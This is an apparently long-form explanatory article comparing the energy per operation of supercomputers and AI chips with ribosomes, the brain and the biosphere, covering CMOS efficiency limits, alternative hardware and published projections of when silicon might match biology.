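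AI chips face the same problem. Each second, an MI355X can read about 8 × 10^12 bytes from its memory and perform 5 × 10^15 8-bit FLOPs, so it must do 625 FLOPs per byte read to run at full speed. A language model writing a reply for a single user reads each of its stored numbers once per word or part of a word and uses it for only two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition, which would keep the arithmetic units at 0.3 percent of their capacity. Operators avoid this by processing many users' requests together, so that each number read is used for all of them. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed.

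Measured results at lower precision are rarer. One comes from a version of HPL that does most of its arithmetic at lower precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. IT-Online reports that El Capitan reaches 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s on this test, 9.2 times its ordinary HPL score. If the whole machine draws the same power on both tests, it uses 1.8 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP.

The Green500 score excludes the electricity that a supercomputer's building uses for cooling and power supplies. Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts for computing, but Alexander Hellemans gives its consumption as 24 megawatts, about a third more, probably because his figure includes cooling. In the best modern data centres, the building adds only about a tenth to the electricity used for computing.

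An estimate for AI work in a data centre can combine these factors. Suppose that an MI355X runs at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak while drawing its full 1,400 watts, that the rest of the server adds a third to the power, and that cooling adds a tenth to the total:

1,400 W × 1.33 × 1.1 ÷ (0.4 × 5 × 10^15 per second) = 1.0 × 10^-12 J per FLOP

This is almost four times the chip's figure at peak. The estimate depends on the assumed utilisation and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it is consistent with El Capitan's measured result.

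| What is counted | Joules |
|---|---|
| One transistor switching | 2.5 × 10^-17 |
| One bit sent 1 mm across a chip | 5 × 10^-14 |
| One 8-bit FLOP, AI chip at peak | 2.8 × 10^-13 |
| One 8-bit FLOP, AI data centre | 1.0 × 10^-12 |
| One 32-bit multiplication, arithmetic unit only | about 10^-12 |
| One 64-bit FLOP, KAIROS on HPL | 1.4 × 10^-11 |
| One 32-bit number read from memory | 1.6 × 10^-10 |
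| One 64-bit FLOP, El Capitan on HPCG | 1.7 × 10^-9 |

### Converting FLOPs into bit operations

Comparing supercomputers with cells also requires converting between units. A ribosome's work is easy to express in bits, because each amino acid is a choice among twenty, but supercomputers are rated in FLOPs. Writers therefore assume that a FLOP equals a certain number of bit operations. There is no standard value, and reasonable choices differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

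The generalized Landauer bound gives the smallest count. A 32-bit multiplication discards about 32 bits and a 64-bit one about 64, so the minimum energy for a 64-bit multiplication is about 64 kT ln 2. Laughlin's rule of thumb of 100 bit operations per FLOP is close to this count.

An average floating-point operation (FLOP) takes roughly 10,000 operations by logic gates, the small circuits that combine two bits into one. A 64-bit multiplication involves 2,809 single-digit products, each of which takes one gate. Adding up the products takes about as many one-bit additions, at around five gates each, which brings the total to about 17,000 gate operations. The average is lower because real designs use shortcuts and a floating-point addition needs far fewer gate operations.

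*Efficiency of a representation*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, avoids the conversion by comparing what cells and chips achieve with the same energy. The slides estimate that making one bit of mRNA and switching one small transistor each take 100 kT, or 4.1 × 10^-19 joules. But a digital circuit needs 10^4 switches to multiply two 8-bit numbers, so by this account silicon's inefficiency comes from how it represents numbers, and smaller transistors would not fix it. The transistor figure is optimistic, at about a sixtieth of the ½CV² estimate above. Still, much of the energy in a FLOP does come from the number of steps that digital arithmetic requires, and the rest comes from the energy of each step.

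### The supercomputer figure from 2017

Kempes and colleagues report that the best supercomputers use about 5.27 × 10^-13 joules per bit operation. They do not show how they obtained this number, but they cite Laughlin's 2014 calculation for the biosphere and the DNA estimate by Landenmark and colleagues. The likely origin is Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer when Laughlin was writing:

17.808 × 10^6 W ÷ 33.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 5.27 × 10^-10 J per FLOP

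The digits match exactly, but the result is 1,000 times larger. Kempes and colleagues may have assumed 1,000 bit operations per FLOP or made a unit error. A thousand is defensible either way, since it lies between the number of discarded bits and the number of gates, but it is ten times Laughlin's value.

Tianhe-2 was also no longer the fastest supercomputer by 2017. Sunway TaihuLight, another Chinese machine, had overtaken it in 2016 and used about a third as much energy per FLOP. Silicon figures go out of date quickly. *Bit operations*, a later post on Laughlin's blog, reports that supercomputers became about 1,000 times more efficient over twenty years.

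Kempes and colleagues compare the supercomputer with translation by measuring each against its own minimum energy. The supercomputer uses 1.8 × 10^8 times the Landauer bound and the ribosome uses 26 times its minimum, a gap of about 7 million. Comparing joules directly, 5.27 × 10^-13 per bit operation against 3.17 × 10^-19 per amino acid, gives a gap of only 1.7 million, because it sets one bit against an amino acid, which is equivalent to 4.3 bits.

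The published paper puts this gap at about six orders of magnitude, though 7 million is closer to seven. In the Santa Fe Institute's press release, *The astonishing efficiency of life* (Marshall, 2017), Kempes gives a much smaller figure, saying that translation is "about 100,000 times more efficient than a computer".

The press release probably repeats an error from an earlier draft. The June 2017 preprint by Kempes and colleagues uses the same 5.27 × 10^-13 joules but places supercomputers about seven orders of magnitude above the Landauer bound, which should have been eight, and about five behind translation. The published version corrects these to eight and six, but the press release, which came out four days later, still gives the equivalent of five.

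Assuming 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, the same calculation for KAIROS gives 1.36 × 10^-14 joules per bit operation. This is 4.8 million times the Landauer bound and 190,000 times less efficient than translation. The press release's figure was about 70 times too small in 2017 but is now roughly right.

The gap changes in proportion to the conversion:

| Bit operations per 64-bit FLOP | Basis | Gap to translation, Tianhe-2 | Gap to translation, KAIROS |
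|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Bits discarded by a multiplication | 110 million | 2.9 million |
| 100 | Laughlin's rule of thumb | 72 million | 1.9 million |
| 1,000 | Implied by Kempes and colleagues | 7.2 million | 190,000 |
| 10,000 | Rough count of logic gates | 720,000 | 19,000 |

The choice of conversion matters more than the 39-fold improvement in efficiency from Tianhe-2 to KAIROS. The most consistent value for comparing each system with its own minimum is 64, because Kempes and colleagues leave the ribosome's chemistry out of its minimum, and treating a FLOP the same way means leaving out the gates inside the circuit. By this standard, their figure of 7 million was too low, and the gap today is still about 3 million.

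### Three gaps

The next table gives the gap between silicon and biology for translation, the brain and the biosphere. Each number is silicon's energy use divided by biology's, so a value below 1 means silicon uses less energy. The rows for translation and the biosphere assume 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, as in the original comparison. The brain's figures assume it runs on 20 watts. The last column applies only to the brain because the conversions above are for 64-bit numbers.

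| Biological system | Biological figure | Tianhe-2, as used in 2017 | KAIROS, 64-bit | AI data centre, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, each side against its own bound | 26 times the bound | 7.2 million | 190,000 | – |
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-12 J per FLOP | 260 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-14 J per FLOP | 26,000 | 680 | 50 |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-16 J per FLOP | 2.6 million | 68,000 | 5,000 |
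| Biosphere copying DNA, per joule of sunlight | 5 × 10^-13 J per bit operation | 1.05 | 0.03 | – |

If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work, an AI data centre already uses half as much energy per operation as the brain. If the work takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the data centre uses 5,000 times as much. Carlsmith's range of plausible values is therefore too wide to establish which system is more efficient, although most of it favours the brain.

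The 2017 supercomputer, Tianhe-2, was almost as efficient as the biosphere, at 1.9 × 10^12 bit operations per joule of electricity compared with Laughlin's estimate of 2 × 10^12 per joule of sunlight. This match depends on the factor of 1,000. With the factor of 100 that Laughlin chose alongside his biosphere estimate, Tianhe-2 drops to 1.9 × 10^11 and the biosphere is about ten times as efficient. KAIROS leads the biosphere with either factor, by 37 times with 1,000 and about four times with 100.

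Even this lead depends on counting DNA rather than amino acids. Kempes and colleagues estimate that the biosphere adds 3.65 × 10^13 amino acids per joule of sunlight. At 4.3 bits each, this is 1.6 × 10^14 bits per joule, about twice what KAIROS achieves with the 1,000-to-one conversion.

### How the boundary changes the answer

Supercomputers can be millions of times less efficient than life in one comparison and equal to it in another because the two calculations include very different energy uses on the biological side. Copying a nucleotide takes 12 ATP equivalents, or 9.5 × 10^-20 joules per bit operation at Laughlin's ten bit operations per base pair. Dividing all the sunlight that reaches the Earth by the bit operations in the same copying gives 5 × 10^-13 joules per bit operation, 5 million times as much, because most of that sunlight never goes into copying DNA.

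The translation gap has the opposite problem, because it compares one component of a cell with a complete computer. The energy for a ribosome's step excludes the membranes, pumps and repair systems that keep the ribosome working, while the supercomputer's figure includes memory, wiring and processors waiting for data. Two adjustments make the scope of the two figures more alike.

The first comparison is between the ribosome and a single transistor. A transistor switching at 2.5 × 10^-17 joules uses 8,500 times the Landauer bound, about 330 times the ribosome's 26. That is still a large gap, but far smaller than a factor of 7 million. The comparison somewhat favors silicon, because storing a bit takes several transistors and some wire.

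The second is to count all the energy that organisms use as energy for building protein. Organisms release about 280 terawatts through respiration and, by the earlier estimate from turnover, add about 2 × 10^31 amino acids per second. That is 1.4 × 10^-17 joules per amino acid, or about 1,100 times the minimum. The gap between KAIROS and life then shrinks from a factor of 190,000 to about 4,000. This method understates biology's efficiency because it treats everything else that organisms do as overhead for making protein.

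The brain comparison is better balanced, since it uses the total power of both systems. If it counted all of the data centre's power but only the 0.1 watts that Levy and Calvert assign to computation in the cortex, the data centre would be 100 times less efficient than the brain, even if the brain performs only 10^13 FLOP/s. Stiefel and Coggan instead count more on the silicon side, by including the energy a computer needs to simulate the biology of neurons in detail. They concluded that the brain was at least 9 × 10^8 times more efficient, even before correcting for how slowly the simulation ran.

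The biosphere comparison also mixes two kinds of energy, because Tianhe-2 and KAIROS run on electricity and plants run on sunlight. If solar panels that convert 20 percent of sunlight into electricity powered both computers, their bit operations per joule of sunlight would be a fifth of the figures above. Tianhe-2 would have been a fifth as efficient as the biosphere, and KAIROS would be about seven times as efficient.

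## How fast silicon improves and where its limits lie

The energy computers use per operation halved about every 1.6 years in the second half of the twentieth century, and has halved every two to three years since about 2000. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that CMOS processors can become about 200 times more efficient than Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, before they reach physical limits. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's processors.

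### Why smaller transistors use less energy

A transistor represents a bit by being on or off, so engineers can shrink it without changing the result of a calculation. In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks contrasts this with storing energy, which takes a certain number of atoms whatever the design. Halving the size of a battery therefore halves the energy it holds.

Shrinking a transistor saves energy. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could divide a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. Its capacitance then falls by that factor too. Each switch takes ½CV² of energy, where C is capacitance and V is voltage, so the energy per switch falls by the cube of the factor. If a new generation of transistors is 1.41 times smaller in each direction, twice as many fit in the same area, they switch 1.41 times faster, and the energy per switch falls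 by a factor of 2.8. The power per square millimetre stays the same, so the chip gets no hotter.

With a new chip generation every two years, Dennard scaling alone would double efficiency every 1.3 years. Koomey measured a slightly slower long-run trend, with efficiency doubling every 1.57 years, but that trend starts in 1946, when computers used vacuum tubes. He argued in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) that the trend is characteristic of any technology that computes by switching electrons. Designers make such machines faster by shrinking components, lowering their capacitance and shortening the time signals take to travel between them, and these changes also save energy.

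Dennard scaling ended because transistors leak current when switched off. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage reaches a threshold, and designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower this threshold to keep the transistor fast. But a lower threshold increases leakage. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold can multiply leakage by up to ten, so a 0.3-volt reduction could multiply it by up to 100,000. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that leakage rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10 percent in chips with 0.1-micrometre features. Supply voltages almost stopped falling in the mid-2000s, although Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000. Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts.

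At a fixed voltage, energy per switch falls in proportion to capacitance, by a factor of 1.41 per generation, so efficiency would double only every four years.

Engineers later brought leakage under control with the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of the current-carrying channel. According to figures used by Ho and colleagues, 80 billion transistors of the older type could leak 520 watts, compared with about 0.01 watts for the same number of FinFETs. FinFETs did not restart Dennard scaling, because lowering their threshold voltage still raises leakage steeply, an effect that comes from the thermal energy of electrons.

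### Four rates of growth

Moore's original forecast was about the number of components on a chip. According to Brooks, Moore had data for only four years, 1962 to 1965, when the count doubled each year from 8 to 64, and he predicted ten more years of annual doubling. Koomey (2011) gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years for transistors per chip between 1971 and 2006.

The trend has since slowed only slightly. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the H100, from 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. But some of this growth came from larger chips, as the H100 covers 814 square millimetres and Intel's chip covered about 12. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years. This slower rate is the relevant one for energy, because the savings come from smaller transistors.

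Koomey's law describes the trend in computations per joule. Koomey reanalysed his data for the years after 2000 and found that efficiency at peak output doubled every 2.6 years. Figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this trend almost exactly. He also found that efficiency improved faster in typical use, when a computer is mostly idle. The faster rate matters for laptops, but supercomputers and AI data centres run much closer to full load.

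*Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found a similar slowdown in supercomputers. Across 9,682 machines from the TOP500 lists of 2008 to 2023, efficiency doubled every 2.29 years and performance every 1.85 years. Because performance grew faster than efficiency, power use also grew, doubling about once a decade. The two large machines compared earlier fit the efficiency trend well. El Capitan, which entered the list in 2024, uses about 1/33 as much energy per FLOP as Tianhe-2 did in 2013, or one doubling in efficiency every 2.3 years.

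The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved a little faster. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the doubling time for leading chips at two years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview, *AI energy use*, still gives about 40 percent a year. Complete AI supercomputers became about 34 percent more energy-efficient each year up to early 2025, almost entirely because operators bought better chips.

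Total installed computing power grows much faster than any of these, because companies also buy more chips every year. The best data cover only dedicated AI chips from five large designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026, about half of the 30 million that Laughlin guessed for his comparison with the biosphere. The count includes chips not yet installed and does not subtract retired ones. For most chip types, the estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

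This stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. However, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. The stock is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, its growth will slow towards that rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* already reports growth of 2.6-fold in a year.

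Over a decade, these rates would lead to very different results:

| Measure | Period of the data | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2006 | 1.8 years | 47-fold |
| Computations per joule, all computers | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | 83-fold |
| Computations per joule, all computers | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| FLOP per joule, supercomputers | 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | 21-fold |
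| FLOP per joule, leading AI chips | to 2024 | 2 years | 30-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2024–2026 | 9 months | 10,000-fold |

The trend in the last row is the least likely to continue for ten years, because it depends on electricity. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, nearly 1 percent of the world's average electricity use of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, power use grows 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, AI chips would need as much electricity as the whole world uses now in about eight years.

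Efficiency has contributed little to the recent growth. The 30 gigawatts include a 2.5-fold allowance for servers, networking and cooling, which leaves 12 gigawatts for the chips themselves, or about 800 watts per H100-equivalent. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. On average, then, the world's AI chips are no more efficient at 8-bit arithmetic than a chip from 2022. (The earlier estimate for an AI data centre assumed much lower overheads. With Epoch's allowance it would rise from 1.0 × 10^-12 to about 1.8 × 10^-12 joules per 8-bit FLOP.)

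### Gains that cannot continue indefinitely

Part of the improvement in AI chips comes from using shorter, less precise numbers and more specialised circuits. According to Epoch AI, the raw number of operations per second that a graphics chip can perform has grown by about 20 percent a year, and lower precision and tensor cores have added to that. Tensor cores are circuits that only multiply tables of numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, they can make a chip ten or more times faster at low precision than at the traditional 32 bits.

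Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips at a constant 32-bit precision, or growth of 29 percent a year. Epoch's figure for AI chips is 40 percent a year.

Most of the efficiency gain between two chips already mentioned came from using shorter numbers. At peak speed, an H100 uses 3.5 × 10^-13 joules per 8-bit FLOP. AMD's MI355X, which came out almost three years later, uses 2.8 × 10^-13, only a 1.25-fold improvement. But the MI355X can also work with 4-bit numbers, at 1.4 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. That is a 2.5-fold improvement on the H100's 8-bit figure, about what 40 percent a year would produce. This comparison covers only two chips from different makers, so it does not establish a trend.

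Designers have shortened the numbers chips compute with from 64 bits to 4 in four halvings, and two more would reach the one-bit limit. On current chips each halving roughly doubles the number of operations per joule, so the remaining two would yield about a fourfold gain, and only for tasks that tolerate such low precision.

Specialisation also has a limit, although it is further away. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need only 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors as the multiplication requires. The rest control the calculation, move data and let the chip run different programs. A designer could remove some of them, but the chip could then do fewer things.

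### The limit for CMOS

Ho and colleagues calculate how efficient a CMOS chip could become if engineers optimised everything for energy. They choose 4-bit arithmetic, the lowest precision they consider realistic, and add the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They leave out leakage because their calculations suggest it would be comparatively small unless voltages were extremely low. Each input has a wide range, and the midpoints below are geometric, meaning halfway along the range on a logarithmic scale.

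| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Transistor switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

Ho and colleagues start their estimate of the minimum energy per switch from the Landauer bound. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times that energy, and they widen the range to cover several published estimates. Even the top of the widened range is 1/25 of the 2.5 × 10^-17 joules that a present-day transistor uses per switch.

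The number of switches comes from the design of a 4-bit multiplier. It has 16 gates that each multiply two digits and 12 small circuits that add up the results, 368 transistors in total. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, since a circuit designed as a whole needs slightly fewer. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch in each cycle, which gives a minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits add ten times as many.

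Wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and making them thinner raises their resistance, which slows signals. Better insulation between them could lower the capacitance by a factor of about four at most. The main hope is to make wires shorter by packing transistors more closely. A chip now has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, roughly five times the spacing between neighbouring gates.

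Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. In theory, transistors can still switch at 36 millivolts. But they switch more slowly at low voltage, so they leak current for longer during each operation. Several studies found that total energy per operation is lowest at about 200 millivolts.

At the midpoints, the calculation is

transistors: 300 × 1.7 × 10^-19 J = 5.2 × 10^-17 J per FLOP

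wires: 300 × 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m × 4.9 × 10^-8 m × (0.24 V)² = 5.5 × 10^-17 J per FLOP

The two energy requirements are almost equal, and together they limit efficiency to 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times and found a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15. Their result is lower because one requirement is much larger than the other in most draws. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

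The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues' limit is for 4-bit numbers, so they divide it by 16 (four squared) to account for 16-bit numbers being four times as long. The resulting limit is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency, which leaves 7.7 doublings. The range within one standard deviation is 5.4 to 10 doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years from 2022, chips would reach the central estimate in about 2037. If it doubles every 2.7 years, they would reach it in about 2043.

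The number of doublings left also depends on precision. In the model, halving the number of bits cuts the energy per FLOP to a quarter, but on real chips it only cuts it to about half. The MI355X therefore has about 7.4 doublings left at 16 bits, 8.4 at 8 bits and 9.4 at 4 bits. At 8 bits the limit is 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, which is above the brain's efficiency if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s but below it if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s.

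Real computers will probably stop short of this limit. The model includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, and fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, as much energy as 23,000 4-bit FLOPs at the limit. But past estimates of this kind have been too cautious, or at least easy to misread. In 2005 Michael Frank put the maximum for the technology of the time at about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule, and KAIROS now achieves seven times as many with newer technology. Ho and colleagues give ranges partly so that others can test their forecast more fairly.

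The industry's own roadmap, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), projects much less shrinking. Ho and colleagues report that its 2022 edition projects that the spacing between gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, voltage will drop to 0.6 volts, and wire capacitance per metre will not fall. If wires shorten in proportion to gate spacing, the energy needed to charge them would fall by a factor of 1.7, which is less than one doubling of efficiency in 15 years. Nearly all further progress would then have to come from better circuit design, lower precision and less movement of data.

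### Technologies that could pass the limit

The CMOS limit applies to digital chips that keep memory separate from logic and turn the energy of each switch into heat. A computer without one of these features could in principle do better. Rival designs have had little success so far, which Brooks attributes to Moore's law. Designs such as the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer from the 1980s, lost their advantage within a few years because ordinary chips kept improving. When CMOS improves more slowly, ordinary chips take longer to catch up with new designs.

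**Reversible computing.** An ordinary circuit loses ½CV² whenever it charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V, because the full voltage arrives at once. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is only about CV² × RC/t, where R is the circuit's resistance. A circuit that takes ten times longer loses about a tenth as much energy. The power supply can also recover the stored energy afterwards. If the circuit's logic is reversible too, so that it never erases a bit, the Landauer bound sets no minimum on the loss.

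Running chips slowly to save energy makes economic sense only if hardware becomes far cheaper or electricity far scarcer. At the 2023 prices that Ho and colleagues quote, an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Running such chips ten times slower would require ten of them for the same throughput, adding $270,000 of hardware to save $2,700 of electricity. University groups have built small versions of these slowly charged circuits, known as adiabatic circuits, since the 1990s. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported recovering some of the energy used by a test chip, but the company made the measurement itself, on a small circuit rather than a complete processor.

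**Superconducting logic.** Some materials lose all electrical resistance when very cold, and circuits made from them can switch with extremely little energy. In 2021 a group at Yokohama National University described a working 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 superconducting switches, each using about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per operation. This is less than the Landauer bound at room temperature, but more than the bound at the chip's operating temperature of 4.2 kelvin, which is only 4 × 10^-23 joules.

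Refrigeration offsets most of the gain. Removing one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin requires at least 70 joules of work, and practical refrigerators need several hundred to a thousand. At 1,000 joules of work per joule of heat, each switch uses 1.4 × 10^-18 joules, about 18 times less than a present-day transistor but slightly more than Ho and colleagues' worst case for an ideal transistor. Superconducting wires lose almost no energy, which would improve the comparison for a complete chip. But the switches are much larger than transistors, and nobody has built a dense superconducting memory to go with them.

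**Analogue and neuromorphic chips.** An analogue chip can store each number of a neural network as the conductance of a tiny component. When a voltage is applied to the component, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the circuit multiplies without logic gates. Currents that meet on one wire add together. The chip also computes where the numbers are stored, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory. An IBM team reported in *Nature Electronics* in 2023 that a 64-core chip of this kind achieved 9.76 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule. This is 2.7 times the peak efficiency of the MI355X, but only about 1/120 of the CMOS limit at the same precision. Much of the energy goes into converting signals between analogue and digital form, and noise limits accuracy.

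Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain, such as placing memory beside the circuits that use it or computing only when a spike arrives. The most convincing measurement is for NorthPole, another IBM chip, which the company's researchers described in *Science* in 2023. On a standard image recognition task, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with the same generation of transistors. NorthPole is a digital CMOS chip, so its arithmetic is still subject to the limit. It saves energy by holding the whole network in its own memory of about 200 megabytes, so a large language model would have to be spread across many chips.

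**Thermodynamic computing.** Ordinary chips use enough energy per switch to overcome random thermal noise, while thermodynamic computers use the noise to compute. An engineer sets up a circuit so that its random fluctuations follow a chosen probability distribution, then reads the answer from repeated measurements. In *Nature Communications* in 2025, researchers at Normal Computing, a start-up, described a circuit board with eight connected cells that generated random samples and inverted small matrices. They projected an energy advantage for much larger versions but did not measure one. Another start-up, Extropic, has claimed a 10,000-fold energy saving on simple image generation, based on simulations of hardware it has not yet built at that scale.

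## Projected parity dates and how uncertain they are

Published projections put silicon's parity with the biosphere between about 2035 and 2185. They are based on different quantities, including stored data, messages and DNA copying, but most estimate when the gap will close by assuming that the silicon figure will keep doubling at a steady pace. Forecasts of parity with the brain are older, and most of their dates have passed, so they can be checked against the computers that existed by then.

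### Stored data and DNA

*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) compares the world's digital storage with the DNA in all living cells. It takes its DNA total, 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, from Landenmark and colleagues. At two bits per base pair, this DNA could hold 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. The paper estimates digital storage in 2014 at 5 × 10^21 bytes by extrapolating an earlier survey. The DNA figure is 2.7 × 10^15 times larger, so digital storage would have to double about 51 times to match it.

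Gillings and his coauthors expected storage to keep growing by 30 to 38 percent a year and to catch up in about 110 years. Only the 38 percent rate gives that result, with parity in 2124. At 30 percent, parity takes 135 years, until 2149. Their paper also gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, which puts parity in 2142. In Macquarie University's *Man vs Wi-Fi*, Gillings shortened the forecast to "about a hundred years" and applied it to the internet alone.

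This parity is only in storage, not in operations, and it depends on counting every copy of every genome. An archive with one genome per species would need less than 10^18 bytes, assuming a generous trillion species of microbes at 3 million base pairs each and 10 million other species at a billion each. Digital storage in 2014 was already 5,000 times larger than that.

Storing the full total of 1.3 × 10^37 bytes would require far denser media than anyone can build now. A large hard drive holds about 30 terabytes and weighs 0.7 kilograms, so enough of them to hold that total would weigh about four times as much as the Moon. Even a device that kept each bit in a single silicon atom would need about 5 billion tonnes of silicon.

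### Microbial signals and internet traffic

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, compared communication instead of storage. On the biological side they counted the chemical signals that prokaryotes exchange in biofilms, the layers of cells that grow on surfaces. They multiplied four numbers:

7 × 10^29 cells × 6 neighbours × 0.004 signalling × 10^-4 bits per second = 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second

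Six is the number of nearest neighbours in a tightly packed flat layer. The 0.004 comes from assuming that 40 percent of cells are active at any moment and that active cells signal 1 percent of the time.

The paper's figure for silicon is internet traffic, which was 3.8 × 10^14 bits per second in 2017, about 1,200 times its estimate for all human conversation at 39 bits per second for each speaker. The networking company Cisco expected traffic to grow by 26 percent a year, which doubles it every three years. At that rate, closing the 4.4-billion-fold gap takes 32 doublings, or 96 years, which puts parity in 2113. A University of Arizona news item, *Estimating the Transmission of Information at a Global Scale* (2023), gives the wait as "as little as 90 years", but 90 years is the paper's central result, not its minimum.

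The signalling rate is the least certain of the four biological inputs. Lingam and colleagues cite experiments in which *E. coli* took in or passed on information at about 10^-2 bits per second, but they used the rate of 10^-4 that another group measured in bacteria engineered to send data. The higher rate would make the gap a hundred times larger but delay parity by only 20 years, to 2133. If active cells also signalled all the time, parity would be delayed another 20 years, to 2153.

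The microbial total excludes animals, plants and other eukaryotes because they have about a thousand times fewer cells, but nerve cells signal much faster than bacteria. In each human brain, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. If each spike carries one bit, 8 billion people account for 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^24 bits per second. Adding the top of this range to the microbial total delays parity by about seven years.

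The growth rate has a larger effect. At 20 percent a year the wait from 2017 is 122 years instead of 96, and at 15 percent it is 159 years. Lingam and colleagues warn that growth could speed up or slow down over several decades and that sustained exponential growth may be unrealistic.

There are good reasons to expect a slowdown. A rate of 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second is 2 × 10^14 per person alive today, enough for about 10 million high-quality video streams each, and only machines could use that much. Even if the network ran on all the electricity the world now generates, it would have just 2 × 10^-12 joules for each bit, less than half of what a chip needs to read a bit from the memory beside it.

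Internet traffic also excludes most of the communication between machines. An H100 can exchange up to 9 × 10^11 bytes per second with other chips in its server, and this exchange is more like a bacterium signalling to its neighbours than a video call is. If the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count used such links a tenth of the time, they would exchange about 10^19 bits per second. The gap would then be a factor of about 160,000, and at one doubling every three years, parity would come around 2078.

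Lingam and colleagues remark that their date is close to the one for DNA storage. This is a coincidence, since one date is 32 doublings away at three years each, and the other is 51 doublings away at a little over two years each.

### DNA copying

The earliest date comes from Gregory Laughlin's 2014 Nautilus article, *Third Data Server From the Sun*. He estimated that the world's data centres performed 3 × 10^29 bit operations a year, as many as the biosphere performs every second by copying DNA. The biosphere was therefore ahead by a factor of about 3 × 10^7, the number of seconds in a year, or 25 doublings. He wrote that if computing kept expanding at its then-current rate, it would compete with the biosphere in slightly more than 20 years, or around 2035.

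That requires a doubling every ten months, faster than the article's other forecasts imply. Laughlin also projected that computing would grow by a factor of 10^25 in about 125 years, by which time it would use the Sun's entire output. That growth amounts to 83 doublings, one every 18 months. At that pace, computing would reach parity with the biosphere after 37 years, in 2051.

The 20-year forecast also assumes that computers become no more efficient, an assumption Laughlin himself calls wrong. He used the forecast to show how much of the planet's surface computing might cover, but that much computing would need more than the whole surface. He put data centres at about 2 percent of the world's electricity, or roughly 50 gigawatts. Thirty million times that power is about nine times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

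His 2025 post *the singularity* puts the world's computers at 6 × 10^24 bit operations per second, about 630 times the 2014 figure, which implies a doubling every 14 months. At that rate, computers would close the remaining 50,000-fold gap in another 19 years and reach parity in about 2044. The true pace was probably slower, because the 2014 figure covered only data centres.

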